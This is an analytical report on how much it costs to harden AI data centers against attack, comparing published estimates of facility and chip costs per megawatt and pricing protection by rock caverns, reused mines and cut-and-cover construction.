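# The cost of hardening AI data centers against attack, and who would pay it

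## What an ordinary AI data center costs, and what hardening means

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, that powers and cools many thousands of specialised chips used to train AI systems and run them for users. The largest sites draw about a gigawatt of power, enough for around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks such sites through satellite photographs and building permits.

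From above, data center halls could pass for warehouses or factories. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that distinguish them: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of diesel generators, and a substation close by. This equipment usually stands in the open. Operators build for fire, storms and power cuts, and most had little reason to plan for missiles until strikes hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026.

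Protecting such a site takes more concrete, steel or rock, which raises the construction bill. But construction is the smaller part of the cost, since roughly two thirds of the money goes into chips, servers and the network that joins them. A bunker can be very expensive compared with an ordinary hall, but it is much less so compared with the equipment inside. How much less depends on the cost of the facility and the computers, and published estimates of both vary a good deal.

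### What hardening means

Hardening is construction that lets the computers survive an attack on the site. It includes walls, roofs, rock cover, blast doors and metal shields, and protection wherever pipes and cables pass through them. Guards, air defense and cybersecurity also protect data centers, but they serve a different purpose and come out of other budgets.

A designer has to start from a particular weapon, because weapons do their damage in different ways. A drone or a truck bomb wrecks equipment by blast pressure and flying fragments, and enough reinforced concrete stops both. A penetrating bomb is harder to stop because its heavy steel case carries the explosive through the roof before the fuse fires. The defense is to bury the hall under many meters of rock or soil. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere causes no blast damage on the ground, but it produces a burst of electric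 and magnetic fields, known as high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), that drives currents through power lines and cables and can burn out electronics over much of a continent. Ordinary concrete gives little protection against HEMP, so the equipment needs a closed metal box around it, with nothing that carries the current through the wall.

Four kinds of building cover most of the practical choices.

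| Build type | What the builder does | Main threat it protects against | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shielded surface hall | Lines an ordinary hall with a continuous metal shield and filters every cable that enters | HEMP, and smaller radio-frequency weapons | Any explosive |
| Blast-resistant hall | Builds in thick reinforced concrete at ground level, or in a pit with soil on top | Drones, rockets, vehicle bombs, near misses by larger missiles | Direct hits by heavy penetrating bombs; HEMP, unless the hall also has a shield |
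| Reused mine or bunker | Fits out an underground space that already exists | Most conventional weapons, depending on the depth of cover | Entrances; whatever the old site happens to lack |
| New deep rock cavern | Excavates a new hall inside solid rock at a chosen depth | The heaviest conventional weapons and, with enough depth, nuclear explosions nearby | Entrances and surface plant |

These types of hardening can be combined. A steel shield can go inside a concrete hall or a cavern, and a cavern may need one because a cable from the surface will carry an electromagnetic pulse underground. The costs then add up, so it helps to price the concrete, the cavern and the shield separately.

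Every build type leaves something exposed. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips becomes heat, so a gigawatt of computers needs close to a gigawatt of cooling. That heat has to end up in air, water or ground outside the protected space, and power has to come in from outside. Burying the chips while leaving the chillers and substation in the open protects the most expensive equipment, but the service may still stop on the first day of an attack. Whether that is enough depends on the aim, since saving $26 billion of hardware for later use is easier than keeping it running through a war.

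### What an unprotected gigawatt costs

Builders compare data centers by cost per megawatt. The most useful unit is the IT megawatt, which is one megawatt delivered to the computing equipment, excluding the power that fans, pumps and transformers use. The facility cost per IT megawatt, F, covers land, building, electrical plant and cooling. The server cost per IT megawatt, S, covers the AI chips, the servers that hold them and the network between them. The all-in cost is F + S.

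Epoch currently estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for construction. That is $26 million and $12 million per megawatt of IT power.

The figures are based on a stylized model that Epoch AI published in 2026. It describes a typical site owned and run by one of the large US cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", rather than any real campus. Epoch fills the whole gigawatt with one product, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 of the company's B200 chips, and calculates the number of cabinets from the power each one draws. Server and network prices come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. For land, Epoch multiplied the ratio of acres to megawatts at 18 large data centers by an average price per acre. Epoch also includes substations, priced from a grid operator's cost guide, and the fiber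 that links the site to others. The model has no power plant because Epoch assumes all the electricity comes from the grid.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier, puts servers at 60% of the total yearly cost of owning and running the site. That share implies that the $26 million per megawatt splits into about $21 million for servers and about $5 million for the network.

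For the building and its plant, Epoch relies on a construction index from the cost consultancy Turner & Townsend. The firm's 2025 *Data centre construction cost trends* gives prices per watt for conventional air-cooled halls. Among US cities, Charlotte is at $9.5 per watt (equivalent to $9.5 million per megawatt), Phoenix and Columbus at $9.8, New Jersey at $12.9 and Silicon Valley at $13.3. AI chips run hot enough to need liquid cooling, and the firm finds that liquid-cooled halls in the US cost 7 to 10% more than air-cooled ones of similar capacity. Adding that premium gives a US range of roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, though the firm warns that data on AI halls are still limited.

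In the same index, electrical equipment and its installation account for 48% of the construction cost of a liquid-cooled US hall, mechanical plant (mostly cooling) for 33%, the contractor's site costs and fees for 10%, and the building's shell and interior for 9%. Applied to Epoch's $12 million per megawatt, these shares come to about $5.8 million for the electrical plant, $4 million for the mechanical plant, and $1.1 million for the shell and interior. These amounts are slightly imprecise because Epoch's figure also includes land and substations.

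The walls and roof, which a bunker would replace, account for about 3% of the all-in cost. If a builder spent as much on protection as on the entire facility, that money would pay for the ordinary shell eleven times over, enough to buy a lot of concrete. But four fifths of the construction money goes to transformers, switchgear, pumps and chillers, which also need protection if the site is to keep running, and many of them normally stand outdoors.

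Other sources give similar construction costs. The property firm JLL forecasts a global average of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, up 6%, according to Quartz (2026). Costs vary more between countries than between American cities. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt site costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, or $6 million and $10 million per megawatt. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared hypothetical 100-megawatt sites and found that building costs were higher in the United States than in the UAE, although total costs were similar. Because hardening is construction work, it should also be cheaper in countries where construction is cheap, even if they pay no less for chips.

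### Why the estimates differ

Published totals run from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, partly because estimates measure the gigawatt differently. In November 2025 Epoch put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Its current estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Most of the drop comes from the change in unit rather than a fall in prices. IT power includes some equipment that server power excludes, and Epoch puts the ratio of IT power to server power at 1.14. Dividing the older figures by 1.14 gives $26.3 billion for IT hardware and $12.3 billion for everything else, almost exactly the current figures.

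Total site power is a third possible unit. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, estimates a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt of site power. Its example is a campus that draws 200 megawatts, with $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for the installed computers. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power, leaving 166.7 megawatts for the computers. The campus therefore costs about $49 million per IT megawatt, of which $34 million is for computers and $16 million is for the rest (figures are rounded separately).

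Slides from Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh teaches, show that the facility figure is $11 million times the full 200 megawatts. If the $11 million is instead a price per IT megawatt, the measure Turner & Townsend uses to compare halls, the facility should cost closer to $1.8 billion, and F falls from $16 million to about $13 million. The slides also allocate 70% of the computer budget to GPU servers, 15% to the network, 7% to storage, 5% to racks and integration, and 3% to ordinary processors.

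The lowest of the well-known totals is $35 billion per gigawatt, an estimate by the investment research firm Bernstein reported in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It is based on a cost of $5.9 million for each GB200 cabinet, of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is physical infrastructure. GPUs account for 39% of the total, networking for 13%, and mechanical and electrical systems for close to a third.

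Bernstein's gigawatt also appears to be site power. At $5.9 million each, $35 billion buys about 5,900 cabinets, so a gigawatt would supply 169 kilowatts to each. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the similar GB300 cabinet draws 142 kilowatts, and adding a fifth for overhead gives 170. On that reading, Bernstein's cost per IT megawatt is about $42 million, with $24 million for computers and $18 million for infrastructure, and no longer looks low.

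Bank of America's research arm gives a higher estimate, $49 million per megawatt, with 78% going to IT, according to Reuters' *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (2026). That implies about $38 million for computers and $11 million for the facility. Servers cost $31.4 million and networking $4.8 million, while most of the other items, such as generators, switchgear and chillers, cost between $100,000 and $1.1 million each. The report does not specify whether the bank means a megawatt of IT power or of total site power. If the figure is per megawatt of site power, the cost per IT megawatt would be a fifth higher, or about $46 million for the computers alone.

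Chip generation explains much of the remaining difference. Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, prices a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes 3,557 cabinets at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion of computers. Bernstein's estimate for a gigawatt of GB200 systems includes about $20 billion of computers. Both figures appear to be based on site power, so the newer generation costs perhaps 60% more for the same electricity. Nvidia has cited $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein took to refer to future chips. Epoch, however, finds that chip cost per watt has been almost flat over time, so it uses one price for every generation. The Foxconn figure is some evidence that cost per watt is no longer flat.

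Epoch assumes that the grid supplies all of a data center's power, while Bernstein includes generators and turbines at about 6% of the total cost, or some $2 billion per gigawatt. This helps explain why Bernstein's infrastructure figure is the highest of the set. More builders now have to pay for their own power supply. The Information reported in January 2026 that new gas turbines had a three-to-four-year wait and that copper prices had risen 45% in a year. US officials were also pressing data-center companies to sign 15-year contracts for power from new plants.

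The table puts the estimates side by side, in millions of dollars per IT megawatt where a conversion is possible.

| Estimate | Chips assumed | Published total, $ billion per GW | S | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | GB200 | 38 | 26 | 12 |
| Bernstein, in Investing.com | GB200 | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | GB300 | 41 | 34 | 16 |
| Bank of America, in Reuters | not stated | 49 | 38 or more | 11 or more |
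| Foxconn, in Wccftech | Vera Rubin | 47 | 32 or more | 15 or more |

Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave and Crusoe, that rent out AI chips and do little else. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau 2026) puts their capital cost per megawatt at roughly half that of a conventional cloud facility. One reason is that a hundred megawatts of computing equipment, which once filled more than 10,000 racks, now fits into fewer than 1,000, so a site needs less land, steel and concrete. Warmer cooling water lets some sites do without chillers. Neoclouds also skip much of the backup equipment, since a training run that loses power can restart from its last saved state. They order equipment in factory-built modules, which can cut construction from two years or more to about one.

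Bank of America puts the cost of neoclouds at $57 million per megawatt, which is above the average. This is compatible with Loizeau's claim if the saving is in the building and its plant, while the bank's total includes the chips. A neocloud would then spend less on the building but more on processors.

The neocloud model's density makes a bunker cheaper, because a smaller hall needs less concrete or excavated rock per megawatt. But part of the model's saving comes from leaving out backup power, which an operator who expects attacks on the grid can hardly do.

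From here on, this report uses Epoch's figures as its baseline, **F = $12 million and S = $26 million per IT megawatt**. Epoch states which kind of megawatt it means and lists the costs it includes, and its model also provides the figures for converting a purchase price into a yearly cost. The main weakness is that the estimate is based on the GB200, which is no longer Nvidia's newest system, and a site that opens in 2027 will probably have more than $26 million of computers per megawatt. The baseline therefore probably overstates the cost of protection relative to the chips at such a site, which is the safer error when testing the claim that bunkers are cheap.

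### What a premium on the building adds to the whole

Let h, the hardening premium, be the extra construction cost of protection as a fraction of the ordinary facility cost F. A site with h = 0.5 costs half as much again to construct. The computers cost the same in a bunker as in a shed, so the extra share of the all-in cost is

extra share = hF / (F + S)

With the baseline figures the bottom line is 12 + 26 = 38. Doubling the facility cost (h = 1) adds 12/38, or 32%.

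| h | Extra cost per IT megawatt | Extra cost for a gigawatt | Extra share of all-in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $1.2 million | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| 0.25 | $3 million | $3 billion | 8% |
| 0.5 | $6 million | $6 billion | 16% |
| 1 | $12 million | $12 billion | 32% |
| 2 | $24 million | $24 billion | 63% |

Protection would have to cost more than three times as much as the entire unprotected facility to double the price of the whole site, which is a reason to think bunkers are affordable. The third column gives a reason for caution, since even 8% is $3 billion, which someone would have to pay.

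The result depends on which estimate is used. Doubling the facility cost adds 32% to the total under Epoch's estimate, 22% under Bank of America's and 42% under Bernstein's, because doubling the cost of a more expensive facility adds more dollars. It is often easier to think in dollars. A vault that costs $12 million per megawatt adds 32% to the cost of Epoch's site, 29% to Bernstein's and 24% to Bank of America's. The facility cost is only the baseline for h. Affordability depends on the cost of protection relative to everything the owner is buying.

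The formula leaves out construction time, so h does not include losses from delay. Loizeau points out that GPUs lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and that a faster build brings in revenue sooner. If digging or welding adds a year to construction, the owner either keeps unused chips in storage or buys them later and forgoes a year of income.

### From purchase price to yearly cost

The comparison so far treats a dollar of concrete and a dollar of chips as equal. They are equal on the day of purchase, but a building lasts much longer than a server. To compare them fairly, Epoch converts each purchase into a yearly charge with a capital recovery factor: the fraction of the price that the owner must earn each year to repay it, with interest, over the life of the asset. It is the same sum that sets the payments on a mortgage. For a discount rate r and a life of n years,

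capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Epoch takes r from the average cost of capital in the computer services industry and gets factors of 0.24 for servers and network and 0.13 for facilities. At a rate of 10%, for example, the factor is 0.23 for an asset that lasts six years and 0.13 for one that lasts fifteen.

Per IT megawatt, the computers cost 0.24 × 26 = $6.2 million a year and the facility 0.13 × 12 = $1.6 million. Running costs add about $0.9 million, for a total of $8.7 million, close to the $8.5 million that Epoch reports. Rounding and Epoch's separate treatment of land, which does not wear out, could account for the difference. Electricity makes up about $0.6 million of the running costs, based on Epoch's inputs of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers at 71% of capacity on average, and 14% overhead. Bernstein's electricity bill is more than twice as high, at $1.3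 billion a year for a gigawatt ($1.3 million per megawatt), because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and, as the total implies, a site that runs at full power all year.

At h = 1, the bunker's extra $12 million per megawatt comes to $1.6 million a year, if the protection lasts as long as the rest of the facility. This adds 18% to Epoch's yearly cost of $8.5 million, compared with the 32% the bunker added to the purchase price. The yearly percentage is lower because the owner replaces the chips several times within the life of the building, and because the yearly cost also includes power and staff.

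The size of this effect depends on how long chips stay useful, which is uncertain. Epoch calculates that the yearly cost of its gigawatt site would rise to about $13 billion if IT equipment lasted three years and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven. Doubling the cost of the facility would add 12% to the yearly cost in the first case and 22% in the second.

A rock cavern can outlast any server by decades, but spreading its cost over more than fifteen years lowers the yearly bill by at most about a quarter, because the owner must still cover the interest. At 10%, the factor is 0.13 for a life of fifteen years, 0.11 for twenty-five, and never less than 0.10 however long the cavern stands. The saving also depends on the hall still suiting newer machines. Loizeau puts current Nvidia racks at up to 142 kilowatts and the next generation at 220, and reports that one-megawatt racks are on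 the company's roadmap, so an owner may have to replace the power and cooling inside the rock long before the rock wears out.

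## Building in rock: new caverns and reused mines

A data hall in a new rock cavern costs more than an ordinary one mainly because of the excavation. The extra cost per megawatt is the volume of rock removed per megawatt, multiplied by the price of excavating a cubic meter and making the cavern safe and dry. Prices from large caverns in Hong Kong and Singapore suggest that excavation for a gigawatt site would cost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion today. Reusing an old mine avoids most of that cost, which is why nearly every underground data center so far occupies a space dug for another purpose.

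### How much rock a megawatt needs

One megawatt runs about seven of the Nvidia cabinets that draw 142 kilowatts each. A cabinet covers less than a square meter, but this estimate allows 3 square meters because technicians need aisles in front and behind. In a hall 6 meters high, which leaves room for pipes, cables and the curve of the roof, each cabinet takes up 18 cubic meters. Network, storage and pumping equipment might need as much space again, which brings the computer hall to about 250 cubic meters per megawatt.

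Transformers, switchgear, batteries and heat exchangers need space too. A rough allowance is 1,000 cubic meters per megawatt if the owner wants all of them inside the rock. Access tunnels, corridors, air shafts and a second exit might add half to the total. If P is the power of one cabinet in kilowatts, the volume per megawatt in cubic meters is

V = 1.5 × (36,000 / P + 1,000)

| Power per cabinet | Rock to remove per megawatt |
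| --- | --- |
| 10 kW | 6,900 m³ |
| 50 kW | 2,600 m³ |
| 142 kW | 1,900 m³ |
| 220 kW | 1,700 m³ |
| 1,000 kW | 1,600 m³ |

Moving from 10-kilowatt racks to current AI cabinets cuts the volume needed by almost three quarters. Even denser cabinets would save little more, because the size of the electrical and cooling plant depends on total power, not the number of cabinets.

The allowances in this formula are guesses, but they can be compared with a real site, Lefdal Mine Datacenter, which occupies a former olivine mine on the west coast of Norway. *The Norwegian Solution* (Andersson, 2026), by the company's commercial chief, describes three-story data halls with floors 12 meters wide and 4 meters high. Each hall has up to 800 square meters of computer space per floor and a capacity of 10 to 15 megawatts, according to *Data mining* (2025), from the trade magazine DCD. The halls alone therefore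 take up 640 to 960 cubic meters per megawatt, compared with 250 in the worked case. Lefdal's halls also take air-cooled racks of up to 50 kilowatts, which need more room.

The mine around those halls is even bigger. DCD counts 14 "streets" on the main level, joined by an "avenue" 300 meters long, and the level has a planned capacity of 80 megawatts. The streets average about 100 meters in length, according to Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine*. If all these passages are 15 meters wide and 15 meters high, which is enough to hold the buildings, the level has about 4,800 cubic meters of space per megawatt. The miners were digging for olivine, so they had no reason to make the passages fit the buildings closely.

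Density has increased quickly at this site. Electronic Design's *Mining for data Lefdal mine becomes container based data center* described the original plan for 300 shipping containers of computers and 45 megawatts of cooling, or 150 kilowatts per container. Andersson now offers containers of 1.5 megawatts.

A reasonable range for new construction is therefore 2,000 cubic meters per megawatt for a compact design to 5,000 for a roomy one, or 2 to 5 million cubic meters for a gigawatt. For comparison, Helsinki has more than 400 underground premises with a combined volume of about 9.5 million cubic meters, according to the Hong Kong Civil Engineering and Development Department's *Hong Kong Underground Space Study Executive Summary*. The same document describes the ice-hockey arena at Gjøvik in Norway, then the widest known cavern in the world, which is 61 meters wide, 91 long and 25 high. A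 gigawatt site would need 14 to 36 caverns of that size.

### What a cubic meter costs

Builders usually excavate large caverns by drilling and blasting. They drill a pattern of holes in the rock face, fill them with explosive, detonate it, clear the fumes and haul out the broken rock. Each round of blasting moves the face forward a few meters, and builders secure the new roof with steel bolts and sprayed concrete before the next round. *Rock engineering practice for development*, an overview of two large cavern projects in Singapore, also covers site investigation, blasting vibration, and grouting, which is injecting cement into cracks to keep groundwater out.

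Hong Kong's Civil Engineering and Development Department has published one of the few general price ranges for building rock caverns. It put excavation and temporary support at HK$1,500 to HK$2,000 per cubic meter (about US$190 to US$260), and a cavern with a final concrete lining at HK$2,500 to HK$3,500 (about US$320 to US$450). The prices come from a study that ran from 2009 to 2011, according to the city's Drainage Services Department, and the rock is mostly granite and hard volcanic rock. They exclude contractors' preliminaries, such as site offices, temporary works and insurance.

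The lining matters because electronics have to stay dry. Norwegian builders have traditionally left it out and relied on bolts and sprayed concrete, while Hong Kong's metro company lines its caverns to a higher standard of watertightness. A data center could save money by leaving out the lining and putting a closed building inside the cavern, as Lefdal does. Andersson calls these "room in room" solutions.

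Data Center Knowledge's *Hong Kong Mulls Underground Data Centers* (2013) reported costs of up to $600,000 per meter of cavern length, without specifying whether these were Hong Kong or US dollars. For a cavern 15 meters wide and 17 high, the size of the main hall at Hong Kong's Stanley sewage works, that comes to about $2,350 per cubic meter. This matches the department's range if the figure is in Hong Kong dollars, but is several times higher than the range if it is in US dollars.

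Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns, which store oil under an industrial island, cost S$950 million in total, and builders removed about 3 million cubic meters of rock at a depth of 130 meters, according to Amberg Engineering's *Jurong Rock Cavern*. That is about S$317 per cubic meter, or US$250 at the 2014 exchange rate. The rock is badly folded and faulted sandstone, mudstone and shale, so the price does not depend on ideal geology. But an oil cavern is easier to finish than a data hall because it does not need a dry room. Water in the surrounding rock is useful there, since its pressure keeps the oil from leaking out.

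| Price basis | Years and rock | $ per m³ | $ million per MW at 2,000 m³ | $ million per MW at 5,000 m³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong, temporary support only | 2009–11, granite and volcanic | 190–260 | 0.4–0.5 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Hong Kong, concrete lining | 2009–11, granite and volcanic | 320–450 | 0.6–0.9 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Jurong, whole project | 2007–14, folded sedimentary | 250 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
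| Cautious price for 2026 | Sound rock | 1,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The last row starts from the top of the Hong Kong cost range for lined caverns. It adds 50% for inflation since 2011, then another 50% for preliminaries, waterproofing, ventilation and unforeseen costs. Both additions are judgment calls, and a builder in good Norwegian rock could probably build for less.

At that price, a new cavern adds $2 million to $5 million per megawatt. This is a hardening premium h of 0.17 to 0.42, or 5 to 13% of the baseline all-in cost of $38 million per megawatt. A hall inside rock needs no weatherproof roof or outer walls, but this saves little because the whole shell and interior of a surface data center cost only $1.1 million per megawatt. Removing heat from the rock costs extra, as does any electromagnetic shield.

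Tunnels and exits have a large fixed cost, which makes small caverns poor value. The two access shafts at Jurong go down 132 meters and cost about S$50 million (around $34 million at the time), including their first galleries, according to Wild Singapore News' *Hard work ahead at Jurong cavern* (2009). Spread over a gigawatt, that is a negligible $34,000 per megawatt, but over a 20-megawatt site it is $1.7 million per megawatt.

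Once the owner of a large site has decided to excavate, going deeper for more rock cover adds little to the cost, provided the deeper rock is sound. Baxtel describes Lefdal's 1,300-meter access road as 14 meters wide and 8.5 meters high. A road with that cross-section that drops one meter in ten would need another kilometer of tunnel to go 100 meters deeper. At $1,000 per cubic meter, the extra kilometer would cost about $120 million, or 0.3% of the price of a gigawatt site.

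Estimates for underground construction are unreliable. The expected cost of the Jurong caverns rose from S$700 million to S$940 million before they were finished. The law firm White & Case calls underground construction "notoriously unpredictable" in time and cost, and says contractors will take on only limited construction risk. The owner would therefore pay for most of an overrun. According to Lim (2014), Jurong took six years to plan and eight to build. It required about as much excavation as a gigawatt data center would need.

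### Digging from above

The alternative to blasting a cavern is cut-and-cover, in which crews dig an open pit, build a concrete box in it, and put the soil back on top. Excavators work faster in the open than in a tunnel, soft ground needs no explosives, and the method works where there is no good rock.

A buried box has to carry the weight of everything above it. Soil weighs about 2 tonnes per cubic meter, so 10 meters of it put 20 tonnes on each square meter of roof, many times the load on an ordinary data-center floor. This makes wide column-free halls expensive, and every further meter of cover requires a stronger roof. In sound rock, a cavern's arched roof largely holds itself up with some help from bolts and sprayed concrete, so going deeper mostly means a longer access tunnel.

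Cut-and-cover construction suits shallow protection, such as against drones and rockets, while a cavern suits deep protection. The owner of a cut-and-cover site can expand by adding another pit next door, if there is land. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* warns that expanding a cavern by blasting rock beside working computers is difficult, possibly dangerous, and often not feasible unless the designers planned for it from the start.

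### Underground data centers that exist

Most commercial data bunkers occupy existing caves, mines and military shelters, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). They are small compared with AI data centers. The figures in the table come from Miller, TechTarget, Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly why not bury them all*, *Data centres* (Smith, 2023), DCD's *Growing underground* (2020) and 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake in Lefdal.

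| Site | Earlier use | Published size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lefdal, Norway | Olivine mine | 37 MW running, 43 MW under construction |
| Under the cathedral, Helsinki | Bomb shelter in granite | 2 MW |
| Pionen, Stockholm | Civil-defense bunker from 1943 | No power figure |
| Green Mountain, Rennesøy, Norway | NATO ammunition store | Six halls of two-story buildings |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers, Pennsylvania | Limestone mine | 330,000 square feet |
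| LightEdge, Kansas | Mine | 102,000 square feet |
| Bluebird, Springfield, Missouri | Limestone mine | About 30,000 square feet |

Lefdal has about 40 megawatts of capacity running. The halls under construction will bring it to about 80, roughly nine years after it opened. DCD lists the company's larger plans as 80 megawatts on the first level to be fitted out, 120 on the next and 200 on a third, which would bring the mine to 400. Microsoft's surface site at Narvik, also in Norway, should have 92 megawatts of IT power by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026).

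New projects are also small or at an early stage. Bahnhof, the Swedish internet provider that runs Pionen, is converting a second wartime bunker in Gothenburg. In the Italian Alps, a data center named Intacture is going into the San Romedio mine, which is still active and also stores cheese, wine and apples (Madgula, 2025, *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps*).

The Springfield site shows how much work an existing mine can need. A local telecom company took over some of the halls left by limestone miners, where rock pillars hold up the roof. DCD reports that crews spent about three years smoothing the walls, laying level concrete floors and installing ventilation and electrical plant. The ceiling is only 25 feet high, too low for a crane, so they had to partly dismantle generators to get them in. Limestone does not conduct electricity well enough to ground the equipment, so the team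 drilled 340 feet down to the water table. When the next owner, Bluebird, added more generators, it had to make a new chimney through the rock, 65 feet deep and 13 feet wide, for exhaust and hot air.

The original design left the generators and cooling plant on the surface. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the company stopped the project and moved that equipment underground too, so this small site has protected its power and cooling machinery since it opened in 2003.

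### Why some sources call it cheap

Trade publications disagree about the cost of building underground, which can be lower than on the surface in an old mine or bunker and higher in a new excavation. TechTarget describes underground construction as "significantly cheaper and faster" when discussing old mines and bunkers, and as more expensive a few paragraphs later, when discussing new excavation. Fadilpasic (2026), in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, makes the same distinction, as do the mine operators Fierce Network interviewed. They said that anyone who dug a new hole would need a stronger shell to bear the soil, and would lose the cost advantage.

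In Kansas City, quarrying companies covered the cost of excavation by selling the limestone as road base and aggregate, and left more than 2.3 million square meters of space that businesses have since developed. A data center builder could also sell its rock, but the income would be small. Two to 5 million cubic meters of rock weigh about 5 to 13 million tonnes. At $10 a tonne, they would bring in $50 million to $130 million, less than 3% of the excavation cost. Hong Kong has studied a version in which the quarry comes first and the cavern is a planned by-product. *An Unprecedented Land Supply Means in Hong Kong* (Tsang et al., 2022) describes this approach as unprecedented in the city.

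LightEdge's chief operating officer, Jeff Springborn, told Fierce Network that the company can put up a cheap shell in a mine in about 90 days, while a surface building that can withstand severe tornadoes costs about $600 per square foot. At the density of Lefdal's halls, a megawatt needs 1,700 to 2,600 square feet, so the surface building would cost $1.0 million to $1.5 million per megawatt. Using a mine therefore saves at most 8 to 13% of the baseline facility cost. This is consistent with the 9% share that Turner & Townsend gives for the shell and interior.

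Lefdal's owners have claimed far larger savings. Construction cost per megawatt is 30 to 50% below the industry standard, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter secures funding for expansion* (2021), and Andersson told Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that the company spends only 40 to 50% of what an above-ground data center would cost. A free shell cannot explain savings of that size, since Turner & Townsend's cost shares imply a saving of 42% even if the shell and the whole mechanical plant cost nothing. Cold water from the fjord next to the mine replaces chillers, and local prices may be low, but another mine might not have either advantage.

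Andersson's own 2026 slides add to the doubt. They put the cost of building a 100-megawatt AI data center at 9 billion Norwegian kroner, about $900 million, or $9 million per megawatt. It is unclear from the slides whether this example is inside the mine. If it is, and the mine costs half as much as a surface site, an ordinary Norwegian data center would cost at least $18 million per megawatt, well above Turner & Townsend's American range. More likely, reuse makes a mine somewhat cheaper than a surface hall, by perhaps a tenth for the shell and more where there is natural cooling.

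Amberg, which designs caverns and so has an interest in the result, once compared underground and surface data centers for a client. Its underground-space expert Antonia Cornaro told Smith that the costs were comparable, though the underground scheme needed some redesign and "a complete rethink" of the cooling. At $1,000 per cubic meter, a new cavern could match the cost of a surface hall only where land is very expensive or the surface building already needs heavy protection.

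### Whether there are enough mines

If reusing a mine is cheap, an obvious plan is to find one big enough for a gigawatt data center. Space alone would not rule this out. Lefdal has 120,000 square meters of potential floor space, which could hold 500 to 750 megawatts at the density of its current halls. The mine under Springfield has about five million square feet of tunnels and caverns. With 25-foot ceilings, that is about 3.5 million cubic meters, within the range a gigawatt needs, although other businesses already use part of it as warehouses.

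Andersson told Capacity that electricity supply, rather than space, limits Lefdal's growth. The site's two connections to the regional grid can each expand to 200 megawatts. The American operators in Fierce Network's article say few suitable mines are near both power and fiber, and Fadilpasic expects no rush into mines for the same reason.

This objection is weaker for a gigawatt site than for a small one. A tenant who wants 5 megawatts has to go where power lines already run. A gigawatt campus needs its own substations and usually new transmission lines or power plants wherever it goes, so its owner can better afford to bring them to a mine. But few mines are candidates, because the mine also has to be dry and stable, with ceilings high enough for modern equipment, a way to get rid of a gigawatt of heat, and an owner willing to clear out other tenants. Racks are also getting heavier. Andersson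 told DCD that Lefdal is preparing for single units of 35,000 pounds, on skids 6 meters long.

The need for protection narrows the list further, because an existing mine's depth is fixed. Existing sites offer very different levels of protection. Springfield has 85 feet of rock above it, LightEdge's Kansas site has 125 feet and Boyers has about 220 feet, while Lefdal's halls are 700 meters inside a mountain. A few mines in the world may be able to hold a gigawatt under deep cover, but a country that wanted several such sites would have to excavate most of them. Splitting a gigawatt among ten smaller mines would widen the choice but require ten sets of entrances, cooling systems and grid connections.

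Some proposals to put data centers at mines would build them on the surface, where they would be as exposed to attack as any other data center above ground. Klein (2026), in *Could Abandoned Mines House Pennsylvania's Unwanted Data Centers?*, reports on researchers who want to use Pennsylvania's thousands of acres of polluted mine land. Building there would put damaged land to use and might avoid some local opposition.

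### Land, permits and noise

Building underground has peacetime benefits, and if they were worth enough, protection would be almost free. The easiest benefit to price is the surface land saved. The Jurong caverns free about 60 hectares for other industry, according to JTC's *A sight to behold*, and Singapore's underground ammunition store frees 300, mostly because explosives stored on the surface need a wide safety zone. Hong Kong's engineers argue that caverns look more expensive than they are in any comparison that ignores the price of land.

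Data centers, however, spend very little on land. Andersson's 100-megawatt example includes 200 million kroner for land, about $0.2 million per megawatt. Even in Hong Kong, the developer of a 240-megawatt site at Sandy Ridge, near the border with mainland China, paid HK$581 million for its land, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Hong Kong*. That is $0.3 million per megawatt, compared with $2 million to $5 million for a cavern.

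The gap is wider in the United States. StorageNewsletter's *Crusoe and Lancium Announce 1.0 Gigawatt AI Data Center Campus* (2026) reports plans for a one-gigawatt surface campus on 270 acres in Childress, Texas. Even if a cavern made all 270 acres unnecessary, land would have to cost $7 million to $19 million an acre for the saving to cover the excavation. Land in rural Texas costs far less, and the underground site would still need surface land for its power and cooling connections.

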